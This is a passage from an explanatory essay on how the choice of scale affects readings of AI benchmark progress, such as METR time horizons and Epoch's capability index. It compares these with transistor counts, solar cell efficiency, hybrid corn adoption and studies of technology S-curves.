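The formula accounted for 85 percent of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, compared with a median of 62 percent for single benchmarks. It turns a steady gain of 0.55 units a year into a horizon that grows 7.6-fold a year. The steady progress on Epoch's chart and the exponential progress on METR's may therefore reflect the same improvement.

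On school tests, too, whether a weaker pupil is catching up with a stronger one can depend on the scale. If the weaker pupil's score rises from 50 to 75 percent while the stronger pupil's rises from 80 to 95, the gap between them shrinks by a third in percentage points but grows by a third in log-odds.

### What survives rescaling

Some conclusions don't depend on the scale. If one model is above another, it stays above after any rescaling that preserves order. Predictions about particular items also stay the same, such as a model having an 88 percent chance of succeeding at a given task. So does the month in which the best score on a fixed test passed 50 percent.

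We can also compare speeds over the same stretch of ability. If one company took 12 months to get from the level of GPT-4 to the level of o1 and another took 18, the first was faster on every scale. A lag measured in months likewise doesn't depend on the choice of scale. In the original Epoch data, the ten best models were within about 0.2 units of one another, a gap that is more meaningful when expressed as a little over four months of progress at the usual rate.

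A sudden change of pace is harder to dismiss than a gradual one, which can disappear entirely when the scale changes. Any smooth rescaling stretches the pace just before and just after a sudden break by the same factor, so a doubling remains a doubling. If progress did change abruptly in April 2024, the choice between a linear and an exponential scale can't explain it.

But the scale itself may not be consistent before and after that point. More than half of the benchmarks in the original Epoch index came out in April 2024 or later. Many of them test programming, mathematics or long chains of steps, which reasoning models are good at. The index allows each benchmark its own slope, but it assumes all the curves have the same logistic shape. If that assumption made the newer tests seem less steep than they are, steady improvement would look faster once the index relied mainly on those tests.

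METR also found an acceleration in 2024, of about 40 percent, but this is only partly independent support. Its suite combines very short tasks with much longer ones, and the join between them could also create an apparent acceleration. Following models from before and after 2024 on a single, unchanging, wide-ranging test would help check whether the acceleration is real.

A unit defined independently of the test, such as an hour of human work, is less arbitrary. Two hours is twice as long as one, which gives METR a reason to prefer its exponential scale, measured in hours, to the logarithm of that scale. Hours of human work also make the result meaningful to someone deciding which jobs to give a model.

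Human time has weaknesses too. If METR's times were all twice as long as an expert's, every horizon would double but the doubling time would stay the same. The doubling time would change if the error were proportionally larger for longer tasks. For example, if the recorded time were the expert's time raised to the power of 1.2, a true doubling time of 157 days would appear as 131 days. Human time also measures a task's length rather than its difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian's finding that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute ones suggests that a task can be much longer without being much harder.

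The time horizon is therefore a sound way to measure how quickly the length of tasks that AI can do is growing. But no one can say whether "ability" is growing exponentially until someone chooses a unit for it.

### One ability or several

All these scales reduce a model to a single number. That works quite well because, as Ruan and colleagues found, models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. The original Epoch index accounted for an average of 71 percent of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81 percent on those with more than 40.

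The remaining differences form a pattern. Claude models did better than the index predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which tests whether models can work out where an image was taken. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. A separate Epoch AI analysis found that two numbers explain most of the variation in benchmark scores. The first corresponds closely to general capability. The second, which the author named "Claudiness", is high for models that are strong at programming and weak at vision and mathematics.

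When abilities differ like this, the ranking depends on the mix of tests. If one model is better at programming and another is better at vision, the first will rank higher on an index with many programming tests and lower on one with many vision tests. Epoch AI notes that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight, even though the questions and answers would be the same.

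The mix of benchmarks can also affect the trend. Suppose models gain one unit a year in programming and 0.2 in vision. An index that gives the two equal weight rises by 0.6 a year. If new benchmarks raise the weight of programming to 80 percent, the index rises by 0.84 a year, an apparent acceleration of 40 percent, even though neither ability is improving faster. The Epoch index doesn't take a simple average like this, but a shift towards programming tests could affect it in a similar way.

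Epoch AI now also publishes separate indexes for software engineering and mathematics. These make it easier to see whether a rise in the general index comes from one field or several, but each specialized index links fewer tests and so depends more on each one.

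## Comparison with transistor counts and other physical measures

Transistors are the tiny electronic switches in a computer chip, and their number is probably the best-known measure of technological progress. The count has no set maximum. If it stopped rising, it would be because the chip industry had reached a physical limit, faced rising costs, or had too few customers for bigger chips. Accuracy on a benchmark, however, may stop rising simply because there are no questions left on which models can improve.

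Other physical measures are more like benchmark accuracy because they have an upper limit. A solar cell's efficiency can't pass 100 percent, and neither can the share of households that own a refrigerator.

### Turning a count into a score

Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004, had 2,300 transistors. The table below follows the count from there, and its last column shows how the same chips would do on an invented test. Suppose someone had collected programs that need anywhere from a few hundred transistors to many billions, and a chip with N transistors could run this share of them:

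*share of programs = N / (N + 1,000,000)*

| Year | Chip | Transistors | Score on the invented test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | Intel 4004 | 2,300 | 0.2% |
| 1974 | Intel 8080 | 4,500 | 0.4% |
| 1985 | Intel 386 | 275,000 | 21.6% |
| 1993 | Intel Pentium | 3.1 million | 75.6% |
| 2000 | Intel Pentium 4 | 42 million | 97.7% |
| 2020 | Apple M1 | 16 billion | 99.99% |
| 2022 | Nvidia H100 | 80 billion | 99.999% |

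The transistor count doubled about every two years over the whole period, but the score follows an S-curve. From 2000 to 2022, the count grew about 1,900-fold while the score rose by just over two points. Someone who saw only the last column would conclude that chips had stopped improving around 2000.

Even counting transistors involves some choices. The H100 has about 68 times the area of the 4004, so part of the growth in transistor count came from making chips larger. The number of transistors per square millimetre doubled only about every two years and eight months. But the unit of counting was the same in 1971 as in 2026, so anyone can calculate both rates and compare them.

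### Four types of scale

The psychologist Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, explained which comparisons a set of numbers allows. A British scientific committee had spent seven years arguing about whether anyone could measure human sensation. Stevens thought the members disagreed mainly about the word "measurement", and proposed four types of scale:

| Scale | What the numbers show | Changes that lose nothing | Example |
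|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Which things are the same | Swapping any two labels | Football players' numbers |
| Ordinal | Which is greater | Anything that keeps the order | Hardness of minerals |
| Interval | Equal differences | Multiplying by or adding a constant | Degrees Celsius |
| Ratio | Equal ratios | Multiplying by a constant | Length, counts |

"Twice as much" makes sense only on a ratio scale, which has a true zero. A day at 20 degrees Celsius isn't twice as hot as one at 10, because zero on that scale is the freezing point of water. Measured from absolute zero, the two temperatures are 293 and 283 degrees, a difference of under 4 percent.

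Stevens considered counting the most basic ratio scale, and in his account only ratio scales properly allow logarithms. A straight line on a logarithmic chart of transistor counts therefore means that the count grew by the same factor each year, whatever unit the chart uses.

Accuracy is harder to classify because it is also a count, but people usually read it as a measure of ability. A model with 190 right answers has twice as many as a model with 95. As a measure of ability, though, accuracy is only ordinal. The better model usually scores higher, but equal gains in score needn't be equal gains in ability. *S. S. Stevens Revisited* reproduces a later table in which Stevens listed raw scores as ordinal and counts as ratio, although a raw test score is often a count of correct answers.

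The type of scale therefore depends on what someone uses the number to measure. Statisticians have argued about the four types since Stevens proposed them. In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, Velleman and Wilkinson object that people who apply the types today still haven't answered the early criticisms.

Strictly, nobody should average ordinal numbers, but Stevens accepted that doing so often gave useful results. The error depends on how unequal the steps are, so accuracy is reasonably safe to treat as an interval scale in the middle of its range but unsafe near 0 or 100 percent.

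### Why physical measures flatten

The speed of a chip's internal clock also has no maximum set by the measurer, yet it flattened. The 4004 ran at up to 740,000 cycles a second. By 2004, Intel's fastest desktop chip ran at 3.8 billion, about 5,000 times faster. Over the next 20 years, the top speed rose only to about 6 billion, because faster switching produced more heat than ordinary cooling could remove.

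When clock speeds flattened, programmers had to adapt by splitting work among several processors. But transistor counts kept doubling throughout, and progress in computing continued.

Some physical measures flatten well short of any physical limit. Cost and demand have kept passenger jets at roughly the cruising speed they reached around 1960. Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003, but it burned a lot of fuel, made too much noise for most overland routes and attracted few buyers.

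Expectations can also affect how fast a technology improves. Moore's law predicted that chips would keep doubling in density, at first every year and later every two. Gordon Moore, Intel's co-founder, suggested that the prediction helped to fulfil itself, as Sood, James and colleagues (2012) note in *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*. Companies feared that rivals would get there first, so they invested heavily to keep up with the predicted pace. If they had expected a plateau, they might have spent less and reached one sooner.

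### Solar cells

A solar cell's efficiency is the share of sunlight's energy it turns into electricity. In May 2024 the Chinese manufacturer Longi announced a silicon cell with a record efficiency of 27.3 percent, according to pv magazine's *All solar cell efficiencies at a glance* (2024). pv magazine's *All solar cell efficiencies at a glance* (2026) reports that Longi later raised the record to 27.81 and then 27.9 percent. On a chart, these small gains look much like those of a benchmark close to saturation.

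The ceiling on solar cell efficiency, though, comes from physics. A cell with a single light-absorbing layer can't use photons, the small packets of energy that make up light, if they carry too little energy, and it loses the excess from those that carry more than it needs. A material that absorbs more of the weak photons gets less electricity from each strong one. The best compromise gives a maximum efficiency of 33.7 percent, known as the Shockley–Queisser limit. Silicon isn't the ideal material, so its limit is lower, at about 29.4 percent. The latest records are about one and a half percentage points below that, so the flattening does show that silicon cells are nearly as good as they can get.

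Each percentage point of efficiency also adds ten watts per square metre in the standard test, where 1,000 watts of sunlight fall on each square metre. This is true whether the cell goes from 10 to 11 percent or from 27 to 28. The second step is probably much harder for engineers, just as the last points on a benchmark can be for AI developers, but it gives the buyer the same extra electricity. One point on GPQA Diamond is about two more correct answers, and those answers have no practical use in themselves.

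Engineers have already passed the single-layer limit with tandem solar cells, which stack two materials so that the upper one absorbs the high-energy photons and the lower one absorbs many of the rest. pv Europe's *LONGi lifts silicon-perovskite tandem cell efficiency to 35.5 percent* (2026) reports that Longi presented a tandem cell with that efficiency in July 2026, and puts the limit for this design at up to 43 percent.

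Longi's tandem cell uses a different technology from silicon cells but is measured on the same scale, so both can be plotted on one chart. In the same light, the tandem cell produces about 27 percent more electricity per square metre than the best silicon cell. By contrast, when a benchmark saturates, a harder test usually replaces it, and the same models score far lower on the new test.

### Adoption curves

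The physical measure most like a benchmark score may be the share of people who use a product. The classic study of adoption is about hybrid corn, which comes from crossing specially bred parent lines and yielded 15 to 20 percent more than older varieties. Iowa farmers planted it on 6 percent of their corn acreage in 1935 and 90 percent in 1940.

The economist Zvi Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, fitted logistic curves to these shares in 31 states, which reduced each state's history to a starting date, a speed and a ceiling:

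| State | Reached 10% of its ceiling | Years from 12% to 88% of ceiling | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa | 1936 | 4 | 100% |
| Louisiana | 1945 | 9 | 53% |
| Georgia | 1948 | 8 | 80% |

Griliches recognised that part of the S-shape came from the measure. A share of acreage can only go from 0 to 100 percent, and an S-curve is the simplest reasonable path between them. Griliches called the choice of the logistic formula "somewhat arbitrary" and used it to summarise the data, much as one might use an average.

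The parameters still reflected farming conditions. Adoption started late in the South because seed companies and research stations didn't have good hybrids for the region until the mid-1940s. It went faster where the extra yield was worth more. Ceilings were low where many farmers would have gained little or nothing. In the dry western parts of Nebraska, Kansas and South Dakota, the share levelled off at 30 to 60 percent, too low for the 100 percent bound to have caused the plateau.

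Griliches (1960), in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, warned that those ceilings would change as breeders developed better hybrids, and expected the South to settle at about 70 to 80 percent. The earlier fits had put the ceiling at 53 percent in Louisiana and 60 percent in Mississippi.

The same article shows that a measure can trace an S-curve without having a fixed upper bound. The numbers of combine harvesters, corn pickers and hay balers on American farms followed similar curves between 1940 and 1959. A count of machines has no fixed maximum, but each farm needs only a limited number of them.

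The shape of an adoption curve also doesn't show what drives it. *Zvi Griliches on Diffusion, Lags and Productivity Growth* (David, 2003) compares several explanations. In one, farmers learn about an innovation from others who already use it. If P is the share who have adopted, new adoptions are proportional to P(1 − P), the chance that a random meeting pairs a user with a non-user. This produces a logistic curve.

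Adoption can also follow an S-curve without any spread of information. David studied the mechanical reaper, a machine for harvesting grain, in the American Midwest before the Civil War. A reaper cost the same on a small farm as on a large one, so it paid off only above a certain acreage. Large farms bought it first. The threshold fell as reapers became cheaper relative to labour and the design improved, and smaller farms followed. If most farms are medium-sized, a steadily falling threshold makes adoption slow at first, then fast, then slow again.

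The same arithmetic turns a spread of question difficulty into an S-curve. More farms adopt a reaper as it gets steadily cheaper, just as a model solves more questions as it steadily improves. David calls most of these explanations "observationally equivalent", meaning that they predict the same curve, so the curve alone can't show which one is right.

Household ownership of refrigerators similarly stops rising once nearly every home has one, even if manufacturers then halve the electricity that refrigerators use. The flat line shows only that few first-time buyers remain. This is useful to a company that sells refrigerators because the number of households in the country limits its market. The number of unsolved questions on a benchmark, however, depends on its designers, who can increase it by writing harder ones.

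### Studies of technology S-curves

Business researchers have asked whether a technology's performance, as well as its adoption, follows an S-curve. Sood and colleagues summarise Richard Foster's 1986 theory, in which progress is slow while engineers solve the first problems, then speeds up as money and researchers arrive. It slows again when the technology nears a limit or when companies begin to invest in an alternative. A technology that slows because investment has moved elsewhere might still have plenty of room to improve.

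Manufacturers can begin to neglect a measure when buyers start to care about something else. Makers of bulky cathode-ray monitors competed mainly on screen resolution until flat LCD screens offered compactness. Sood and colleagues argue that such a shift slows improvement on the older measure. A chart of resolution would flatten partly because manufacturers had started competing on compactness.

*Exploring the Limits of the Technology S‐Curve. Part II* (Clayton Christensen, 1992) uses the history of the disk drive industry to question the usual picture, in which a new technology's S-curve rises past the flattening curve of the old one. In that industry, new companies had an advantage over established ones when they arranged a drive's components in a new way, but not when they improved individual components.

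Sood and colleagues tested the S-curve against other patterns, using 25 technologies in six markets and 804 yearly observations. They recorded the best product on sale each year by the measure that mattered most to buyers:

| Market | Measure |
|---|---|
| Lighting | Lumens (amount of visible light) per watt |
| Computer storage | Bytes per square inch |
| Monitors | Pixels per square inch |
| Printers | Dots per square inch |
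| Data transfer | Megabits per second |
| Car batteries | Watt-hours per kilogram |

None of these is a percentage, but two have clear physical limits. No lamp can produce more than 683 lumens per watt, and a battery can't store more energy than its chemicals can release. The other four have no comparable fixed maximum, although extra pixels are of little use once the eye can't see them.

The researchers held back the last five years of each series to test predictions against them. They compared an exponential curve and three kinds of S-curve with their own model, Step And Wait, in which performance stays flat for a time and then jumps. Step And Wait predicted better than traditional methods such as the Bass and Gompertz S-curves. Exponential growth did not hold generally either, since no market had all its technologies improving at the pace of Moore's law.

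Some of the steps come from how the researchers recorded progress. The best product on sale stays the same until a better one comes out, so even smooth progress in the laboratory would look like a staircase. Frontier benchmark scores also stay flat until a better model comes out. A series of steps can also follow an S overall, so the result doesn't rule out S-curves for individual technologies. But it does show that a smooth curve can be a poor guide to the next five years, even when the measure has no 100 percent ceiling.

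To compare lamps with printers, Sood and colleagues divided each year's performance by the technology's performance in its first year. This works because all six measures are ratio scales. The same calculation gives misleading results for benchmarks. The best standard score on ARC-AGI-3 grew 162-fold in under nine months, while the best score on GPQA Diamond grew about 2.5-fold in almost three years. Most of that difference comes from how low the starting score was on each test.

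### Ingredients and usefulness

Transistor counts are a flawed measure of progress because people value transistors only for what they let a computer do. Most of the transistors in a modern processor are in its cache, a small, fast memory, and doubling the cache doesn't make most programs run twice as fast. The count is therefore a ratio scale for the number of transistors, but at best an ordinal scale for how useful the computer is.

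Accuracy has the same weakness, so this objection removes much of the contrast. Accuracy is even the better measure in one respect, because fixing a real software bug, as SWE-bench requires, is much closer to what people want from AI than a transistor is to what they want from a computer.

Researchers can also count some of the inputs to AI, such as training compute and parameters. These counts are ratio scales with no maximum, but they don't reflect improvements in methods. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, better methods greatly raised the mathematics scores of models of the same size. A chart of parameter counts would have shown no progress among those models.

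An unbounded measure such as transistor count can track the wrong thing, but it has no maximum set by the design of a test. If the highest transistor count stops rising, companies have stopped making chips with more transistors, whether or not more would have been useful. But AI may still be improving when the highest accuracy on a benchmark stops rising at 96 percent, because the score has little room left to rise.

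The most informative measures have a natural unit and track something people want, as lumens per watt does for lighting. For AI, the cost of completing a task comes close. On ARC-AGI-1, GPT-5.2 Pro scored only three points higher than the o3 preview had a year earlier, but the cost per task fell by a factor of about 390. A company can cut its prices without improving its model, but falling costs can still show progress after scores on a test have saturated.

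### Physical plateaus as precedents

Near the top of a benchmark, scores flatten even if AI keeps improving, because they cannot exceed 100 percent. A score of 96 percent on GPQA Diamond is like the Pentium 4's 97.7 percent on the invented chip test, which would have flattened whatever happened to chips afterwards. Flattening at that level is more like the levelling off of refrigerator ownership, which is also capped at 100 percent, than that of clock speeds or airliner speeds, so it is not a sign that AI progress is slowing.

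A plateau far below the maximum score, like the one on ARC-AGI-1 before late 2024, is a fairer match for a plateau in a physical technology. One solar cell design can approach its limit while another still has room to improve, and the same may have been true of methods for ARC-AGI-1. However, physicists could calculate the limit for a single-layer cell and show that a tandem cell would have a higher one. There was no comparable theory for language models, so in early 2024 nobody could calculate how close existing methods were to their limit or how far a new one would go.

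Physical precedents would also be relevant if an AI measure without a ceiling, such as METR's time horizon or the cost per task, flattened. But famous examples would be weak evidence, because someone could pick airliners to predict a plateau or transistors to predict continued growth. A fair estimate would need a sample of technologies chosen without regard to how they turned out, and a count of how many flat periods ended and how soon. The 25 technologies that Sood and colleagues studied are closer to such a sample than a few famous cases are, and in the model that predicted them best, a flat stretch was a wait before the next improvement.
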